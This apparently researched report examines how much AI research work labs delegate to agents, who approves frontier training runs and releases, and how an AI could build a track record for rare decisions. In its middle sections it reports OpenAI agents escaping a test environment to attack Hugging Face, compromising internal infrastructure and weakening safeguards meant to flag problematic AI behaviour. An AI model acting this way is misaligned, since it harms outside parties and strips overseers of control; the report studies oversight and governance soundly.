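In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents ran a whole research project. They studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The researchers scored each method by how much of a performance gap it closed. The bottom of the gap, or floor, was how well the weak supervisor did by itself. The top, or ceiling, was how well the strong model did when it trained on correct answers. The score is then

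share of gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model gets 60% of test questions right and the strong model, trained on correct answers, gets 80%. A method that recovers 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. Several agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them, sharing their findings and trying again. They designed every experiment themselves. In total, they ran for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing.

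The agents had far more working time than the people did. They worked about 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week put in about 80. But the agents' computing cost only $22.50 an hour, and a lab can run many agents at once. Ten agents working day and night would complete 800 hours in less than three and a half days.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. After that, the agents could tell from the score whether an experiment had helped, so nobody had to approve the next one. A complete failure would have wasted only $18,000 and some time. The project was long for agents' work, but its length did not prevent delegation when the stakes were low and the results were easy to check.

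The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A lab that relied only on the score would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Someone still has to decide whether such a result deserves a larger, more expensive test, much like the decision to move from an ablation to an intermediate run.

Claude's other striking results at Anthropic also come from work with a fixed target. The company asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI, and the faster code must still pass a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic has begun to test Claude's judgement about what to try next, but acknowledges that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

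### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) attempts to measure delegation to AI across all of the company's research. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role in it on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

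Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A person still supervised the work that Claude led. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of all the work, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

A person may still make the final decision on work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) repeats an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer may have needed only a minute to answer, but a bad fix could have affected everyone who used the pipeline.

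Anthropic weights each task by the human working time it takes, so the 26% is weak evidence of who makes the largest decisions. Suppose a lab's researchers work 2 million hours a year, and senior staff spend 4,000 of those hours, or 0.2%, deciding on frontier runs and releases. Claude could lead the other 99.8% of the work while people still made all of those decisions. If Claude then took them over too, the index would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

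Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The remaining 12% or so did not, although someone may still have approved them at the end. A share of code changes is not comparable to Anthropic's share of working time, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic delegates twice as much. A corrected typo and an edit to a training recipe also each count as one change, so the figure doesn't show whether Google DeepMind's staff delegate according to stakes, ease of checking or length.

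### Task length and kind of work

OpenAI has published the most about task length. In September 2026, it reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks from the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's November figures, in which agents completed 35% of tasks of that length unaided in October, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the October figure was 46%.

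Agents therefore do somewhat worse on longer tasks, but the kind of work seems to matter more. Between August 1 and October 18, their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to serve models to users. Task length may explain some of this gap if the monitoring tasks were shorter. Ease of checking probably contributes too, since a stalled run is quick to spot, while a fault in serving code may appear only when many people use the model at once.

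OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That share may understate how much planning agents do, because OpenAI measured the amount of text they produced, and a research plan may be a page long while the code to carry it out runs to thousands of lines. The small share is therefore only limited evidence that researchers still do the planning themselves.

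Agents do too much work for people to supervise closely. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. The Rundown AI reports that in October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. At that rate, a researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising would have about 84 minutes for each agent-workday.

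Averages hide large differences in how much researchers use agents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in August the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day on agents, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October the figures were $2,400 and $23,000. A few people may have handed over nearly all their routine work while many of their colleagues still followed one or two agents closely.

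In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and what they called "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Agents were thus contributing to the ideas behind a frontier model, though people still chose which ideas to pursue.

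### Watching a run and deciding to launch it

Agents at OpenAI increasingly monitor training runs, but OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic gives an example of an agent handling a problem during training, when tens of thousands of jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days a person would normally have needed.

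The launch of a frontier run and each later decision have their own stakes, so a lab won't necessarily hand over the whole run last. Suppose a run with Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million lasts a hundred days, a problem arises once a day, and an agent handles 79% of the problems well. If each failure wastes an hour of the cluster's time, worth about $200,000, the failures will cost a little over $4 million in total, less than 1% of the cost of the run. Launching the run with a badly flawed recipe could waste most of the $490 million.

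The 79% figure covers training runs in general, most of which were probably much smaller than a frontier run. An agent might do worse on a frontier run, and a mistake could waste far more than an hour. Monitoring is still easier to delegate than the launch, even though both involve the same expensive computer, because a lab notices a crash much sooner than a flaw in the training recipe.

Agents already take some actions that use few resources but have high stakes. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, brought it back with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In October it disclosed that two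 of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reports.

In these cases the trouble came from agents' actions during testing and research, not from a decision to launch a run or release a model. If a lab requires sign-offs only for launches and releases, no person has to approve such actions in advance. The lab then depends on other defences, such as software that blocks dangerous actions and limits on what an agent can access.

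### The limits of the labs' own data

Each of these figures could change for reasons other than the amount of work that people delegate.

| Published figure | What the lab counted | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of new code | Code added to the codebase | Wordier code |
| Anthropic: Claude led 26% of research and development | Human working time, with ratings from Claude | A more generous rater |
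| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Agents' running time | Slower agents, or agents that repeat each other's work |
| OpenAI: agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | Tasks that researchers chose to hand over | Researchers learning which tasks to keep |
| Google DeepMind: 88% of code changes needed a person | Code changes of any size | Splitting automated work into more, smaller changes |

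The success rates are least reliable for work that is hard to check. OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for measuring success, but it removes many of the cases where an agent's mistake would be hardest to notice. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also used AI to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and an AI judge may miss the same mistakes as the agent it judges.

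When an agent completes a task without intervention, a person may have reviewed the work carefully and found nothing wrong, or no one may have reviewed it. The usage data do not distinguish these cases. The difference matters a great deal for human review, because only in the first case could a person have stopped a mistake.

Staff are not fully reliable judges of how much AI helps them either. Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also cites a METR study in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped up their work. Counting experiments avoids relying on staff estimates, but an increase can have several causes. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person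 in August than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but they also had significantly more computing power available.

Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Even evaluators with inside access may be unable to publish what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and to have them monitor key measures such as its automation index.

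## Who approves a frontier training run or a release today?

At the leading labs, people still make the largest decisions. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The sentence describes current practice and doesn't commit the company to keeping it. It also doesn't specify which people decide or what they know at the time.

The labs' published safety policies partly answer this question. The main ones are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework this summer because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious thresholds.

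All three policies deal with severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A lab that spent $500 million training a harmless but disappointing model would not have broken any of them. Somebody senior surely approves spending on that scale, but the policies don't explain how, so they are useful mainly for finding out who can stop a dangerous model.

### Approving a release

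At Anthropic, the decision is made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's experts first draft a Risk Report, which covers what the models can do, how they behave in tests, which protections are in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

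Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if a major role in the case for going ahead is played by "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The extra approval makes sense because this argument gets easier to make as competitors become less careful, and executives under commercial pressure may accept it too quickly.

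Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so it can release a modest update to a model relying on an older report. It must publish a separate analysis for a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Outside review is required when a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewers get the report only after executives have approved it, at about the same time as the board, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

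OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, leaders from different parts of the company, examines whether the safeguards are strong enough. The group can recommend going ahead, testing further or improving the protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

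OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open up entirely new routes, and it needs safeguards during development as well. Kahn reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in early September, was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. The company, which had also written the threshold, then made the final judgement that the remaining risk was low enough.

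The Financial Times reported that in July, weeks before the decision on Astra, OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team that assessed these risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Google DeepMind's framework gives the least detail about who decides. Once a model reaches one of the framework's capability levels, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before any external deployment. The framework doesn't identify the members of this body or anyone who can overrule it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April revision, calls the governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement. The framework's wording would need little change if AI did most of the reviewing, whereas Anthropic's policy requires the officer to be a member of staff.

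Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment, although the company can skip the tests for small releases to trusted testers. If the model has reached a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. They may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. This is similar to the marginal-risk argument that goes to the board and the trust at Anthropic, but Google DeepMind's framework doesn't require this argument to go to anyone more senior.

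### Approving internal use

A new model can write code and run experiments inside a lab long before its release. Google DeepMind has the clearest requirement for approving such internal use in advance. Its governance function must accept the risk before a "high-risk internal deployment", such as using a model to automate AI research or build internal security systems. The rule applies once a model reaches one of the framework's capability levels for automated research or for escaping human control. For misuse levels, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, the framework requires this decision only before external deployment.

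Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't define which are relevant. It is more definite about what Anthropic must publish. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automating research than any it has analysed publicly. In its next Risk Report, it must also explain how it decided to deploy the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

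A model could do a great deal of work as an agent in the month before the analysis appeared. Publication lets outsiders criticise the decision, but it can't prevent damage that happens before then.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model even if the company never plans to release it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring as the company's safeguards for internal deployment.

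### Approving the training run itself

The three policies are vaguest about the launch of a frontier run. Most of their rules depend on what a model can do, and before training a lab can only forecast that. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability may need better security for its weights before development continues. But the framework states that development can continue without the company finding its deployment safeguards adequate. At Anthropic, it is unclear whether a launch is one of the "relevant" decisions that need the officer's approval.

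Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over competitors and no strong argument that the risk is contained. It can still pause in other circumstances, but only if someone there decides to.

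OpenAI has moved in the other direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model from other systems, and how it monitors the run.
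2. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

OpenAI recommends that the leaders responsible for a training run also answer in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). OpenAI said the recommendations were already being introduced and that it expected to keep changing them.

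The new guidelines give the head of safety a veto, and one objection is enough to stop a run, whereas under the *Preparedness Framework* the leadership can overrule its advisory group. Suppose each of three reviewers would catch half of all dangerous runs and wrongly block 5% of safe ones. If they judged independently, at least one would catch a dangerous run 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³) and block a safe one about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). But they would all read the same safety case, so they would tend to miss the same problems. The dissenting report should help with this if its author finds things that the training team left out.

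The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not pretraining. There is a good safety reason to start with reinforcement learning, because at that stage a model may run code and use tools, so it can do damage while still in training. In pretraining it mostly learns to predict existing text. But the lab may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on pretraining before anyone has to present a safety case.

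OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a run in progress. Under the monitoring rules it introduced in August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The September guidelines add that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, so a person then has to act for the run to continue.

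| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a frontier run | The officer approves "relevant" decisions | Senior reviewers can veto reinforcement learning, under the September guidelines | No risk approval required for further development |
| Internal deployment | The officer approves "relevant" decisions; public analysis within 30 days of identifying a much greater risk | Safeguards for Critical models | The governance function approves high-risk uses of models at certain levels |
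| Release | The chief executive and the officer | The leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The governance function, for models at certain levels |
| Who can overrule a release | Nobody named in ordinary cases; board and trust must approve if marginal risk is central | The board | Not stated |

### OpenAI's pause in July and August

OpenAI's response to its agents' escape in July is the best-documented case of a lab holding back its own training. The agents attacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

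On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that provided containers for training because its own infrastructure had been compromised. Containers are separate software environments in which a model can run code. The shutdown and the restrictions that followed sharply cut the computing used for reinforcement learning while teams adapted their work.

The two-week halt to reinforcement learning covered only the latest models intended for deployment, not all research. Some Astra experiments continued between July 20 and August 6, and most of their computing went to testing the new safety and security measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Before going ahead, the company was using smaller runs to collect more evidence about the model's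 behaviour and to test its safeguards.

On August 7, OpenAI imposed a separate restriction: staff could run Astra only in more secure research environments. The night before, OpenAI had concluded from new test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Many projects had to wait until they were moved to the more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

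In the week after August 7, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. If A is Astra's allocation before the restriction and O is the allocation to everything else, then

0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so O was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class work had therefore been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis. Its share fell to roughly 11%, while the total fell by only about 2%.

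The restriction on Astra seems to have redirected computing without reducing it much. OpenAI says its data are consistent with substitution, and that researchers reported finding other uses for the chips. The July 20 shutdown had a different effect because it hit a service that many kinds of run depended on, so researchers could not simply switch to another model.

This makes it cheaper to hold back one class of run. The $1 million cost of a frontier review in the earlier example was based on the cluster having other work in the meantime, and in August OpenAI's cluster mostly did. The lab still loses something, since the other work is presumably less valuable than what it replaced. OpenAI says that the new security requirements as a whole caused great cost and delays in its frontier research.

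Holding back one model doesn't necessarily hold back AI research, because experiments on other models may produce methods that researchers later apply to the restricted one. That may be fine if the aim is to contain a dangerous model. To give safety research time to catch up, a lab or a regulator would also need rules for how to use the computing power freed by holding the model back. OpenAI also raises this point.

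The figures cover one week at one company and only some of its reinforcement learning. They measure chips, and the same number of chips can produce very different amounts of progress. The company may have planned some of the growth in other work anyway. OpenAI's posts on the pause don't identify who ordered it or who had the authority to end it, so they are better evidence that the company can stop a run than of how it makes that decision.

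There may have been another pause since. On September 29, 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had announced a halt to training its latest models that day, after more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

### What governments can require

Until 2026, a US lab could release a model without involving the government. A June 2026 executive order set up what it calls a voluntary framework, which gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework is a licensing system in practice.

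The strongest evidence for this view is that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing a competitor lose its best models for 19 days, a lab has good reason to treat a request as an order. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

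Officials therefore have real power over releases, but labs and the public know little about how officials use it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the testing framework. Without a published standard, a lab can't easily tell what evidence would satisfy the government.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new frontier models when they release them. Unusually, it also covers models that stay inside the company. The framework must describe how the developer reviews risks when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

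The California law doesn't require the state's approval for any of these decisions. It does allow fines when a developer violates its own published framework, so a company that includes a sign-off requirement in its framework has a legal duty to follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about the cost of five hours of computing on a cluster like Grok 4's. Anthropic keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separate from the documents it uses to comply with such laws, so a promise in the policy isn't automatically enforceable under them.

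The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass that threshold, which can be before training ends. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

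The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI publicly summarizes how it does so in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Of these measures, this commitment comes closest to requiring a decision before or during training, but the company makes the decision itself.

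| Measure | What it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Nothing compulsory; a lab may give the government early access | The lab |
| Commerce Department's use of export controls | Withdrawal of a model after release | Government officials |
| California law | Published framework, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use | The lab |
| EU AI Act | Notification, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports | The lab, unless the Commission intervenes |

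None of these measures requires a government official to approve the launch of a frontier run. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to make the labs' own policies mandatory and have outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforce them. That would add a human decision before training only if the policy that became law required one, and Google DeepMind's current framework does not.

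### Models that never leave the lab

In late November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

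Keeping a model internal stops criminals from using it through a public service, and the lab can watch a few thousand employees more closely than hundreds of millions of customers. But the lab's own agents may still be dangerous. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment, and its victims were outside OpenAI. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

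An internal-only model would also avoid many of the existing checks. The US government's early access is tied to a release date. The EU's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so a model used only internally may fall outside them. Google DeepMind would not need to do its review of misuse risks. Anthropic would still have to publish an analysis within 30 days if the model posed much greater risks, and California would still require summaries of the risks from internal use, but a lab could keep using the model while it wrote these reports.

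A model that is never released could still contribute to research. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January, decides that it is too dangerous to release, and uses it to help design a successor that begins training in June. By then the first model may have written much of the successor's code, and a fault in the first could have passed to the second. Under a system centred on release, the lab has still been cautious and no review has failed. Withholding the first model prevents some harms to the public, but the larger question of whether to build the next one is left to whatever checks exist inside the lab.

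In late November, OpenAI proposed that labs agree on a series of capability limits and be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, as described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI (2026)*. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. To judge when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, alongside other tests. A lab can measure perplexity during training, so the check could apply during development even if the lab never planned a release. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or what a lab would have to show to pass it.

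## How could an AI earn authority over decisions made only a few times a year?

In the earlier cost example, a lab should stop checking its AI's decisions about frontier runs once fewer than about 0.4% of them are mistakes. The lab needs to know the error rate to follow that rule, but it launches too few frontier runs to measure it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an AI has made n decisions of the same kind and none of them was a mistake. If its true error rate is p and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any error rate that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is the 95% upper bound, which solves

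(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Five clean launches rule out only error rates above about 45%. (The 3/n shortcut would give 60%, since it is inaccurate for such small numbers.) Showing that the rate is below 0.4% takes about 750 clean launches.

The table applies the exact formula to the thresholds from the cost example. It assumes a lab that runs 100 ablations a day, ten small projects a week, two intermediate runs a week and three frontier runs a year.

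| Decision | Review threshold | Clean decisions needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 75% | 3 | Less than an hour |
| Small research project | 6.7% | 44 | About a month |
| Intermediate run | 2% | 149 | About 17 months |
| Frontier training run | 0.4% | 748 | About 250 years |

Labs also replace their models every few months. A new model has to build its own track record, unless the lab has good reason to think it makes the same mistakes as the old one.

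Even a good AI would probably make a mistake somewhere in 748 launches. If it was wrong 0.2% of the time, half the threshold of 0.4%, it would have a 78% chance of making at least one. After one mistake, it would need nearly 1,200 launches in total to show that its error rate was below the threshold.

No human executive has such a record either. By the same arithmetic, a research director with five good launches could be wrong 45% of the time. Labs trust people with these decisions because they did well on smaller ones, can defend their reasoning, and have something to lose. An AI could build a long record on small decisions, but that record counts only as far as skill at small decisions carries over to large ones. If a lab treated a clean ablation as worth a hundredth of a clean launch, 75,000 ablations would make up for the 750 missing launches, but the lab couldn't tell from the ablations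 whether a hundredth was the right figure.

### Testing an AI on decisions already made

The easiest substitute for a track record is to test the AI on past decisions from the lab's archive. Staff show it what people knew before each decision, ask what it would do, and compare its answer with what happened.

Anthropic tested Claude models on past research decisions, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course for a while. The models were given only the work before that choice and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated the model's step better 51% of the time for Claude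 Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The choice of cases matters more than this margin, because Anthropic picked moments when the person could have done better. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the person's move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those. If 64% and 20% held for all of a researcher's decisions, the model's choice would be better half the time only if detours made up about 68% of those decisions (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). A model like this could still give a useful second opinion, especially if someone could recognise a detour while it was happening.

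Another weakness is that the judge was also a Claude model, so it may have favoured suggestions that resembled what it would have suggested. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to estimate where they would have led. Anthropic treats the result as an early signal, not a like-for-like comparison with people.

Published experiments can be used to test an AI's decisions without a judge, because somebody has already tried both options. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models a research goal and two ideas from the same paper, and asked which idea had done better on a set of standard tests. They trained GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It then chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Leading models without this training did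 no better than guessing, even with the same tool.

On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%) and a majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). The experts' score rises to 27 if only the best expert on each topic is counted, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts after seeing the scores. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a lab would spend on an expensive decision. The system also scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas, which it can't have seen in training.

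Newer work supports this. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that picked the better of two ideas 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. A lab with thousands of old ablations could probably train a useful model for choosing which to run next, but it has no comparable record of frontier launches. Papers also tend to leave out ideas that failed completely, so choosing between two published ideas is easier than deciding whether an idea deserves any computing.

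Decisions get harder when the evidence arrives late. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 forks from records of agents' work. A fork is a point where an agent could go in two directions and one later proved better. Most of the forks came from software engineering, and 112 came from AI research. Models had to choose a direction without seeing what followed. An answer counted only if the model gave it again with the two options swapped, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 14 models, with 59.7%.

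The models scored 62.3% on average when a decisive fact was already visible at the time of the choice, but only 21.0% when it would take substantial further work to reveal the better direction. Pan and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer made no difference. Stronger models released since then may do better. But a frontier launch is an extreme case of a decision whose evidence arrives late, since the lab waits months to learn whether it chose well.

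### Deciding in the shadows

In shadow mode, a system makes choices that the lab records and scores but doesn't act on, while people still make the actual decisions. Before each launch meeting, for example, the AI could write down whether it would go ahead, which recipe it would use and how confident it was. Nobody knows the outcome yet, so the AI can't have learned it in training, and a bad choice by the AI does no harm.

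Shadow mode does not make the decisions more frequent, however. A lab that launches three frontier runs a year would collect 12 shadow decisions in four years. If the AI agreed with the people on ten of them, that would show that it can recognise the same good decisions as people, but not that it would be safe to let it decide without them. In the other two cases, the lab would follow the people's choice and never learn how the AI's choice would have turned out, which might have been worse even if the people's recipe disappointed.

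With small experiments, a lab can try both options. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, usually in sets of five. The models forecast the results and ranked the experiments in each set by how worthwhile they were. Separate agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

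The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would, but Kanke found no evidence that those choices were better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. The models' forecasts were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals. The models did have plenty of good ideas, as the auditors and novelty judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Seven papers are too few to rule out that the models have a modest skill at choosing among their experiments.

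Kanke also cites a METR assessment of agents inside four frontier labs, which found no evidence that any of the labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. A lab that wanted to rely on agents for these decisions in a few years would have to start keeping records now. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track their use of AI in high-stakes decisions. They also recommend looking back at how well oversight worked, although they expect this to take more effort than their other ways of measuring oversight.

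### Splitting a large decision into smaller ones

A decision to launch a frontier run contains many smaller decisions. In the sparse attention example, the lab has to decide whether the idea works on a small model, whether the gain holds on a larger one, whether the idea fits with the other changes in the recipe, and whether the run is the best use of the cluster. An AI could build a long track record on the first decision and a decent one on the second.

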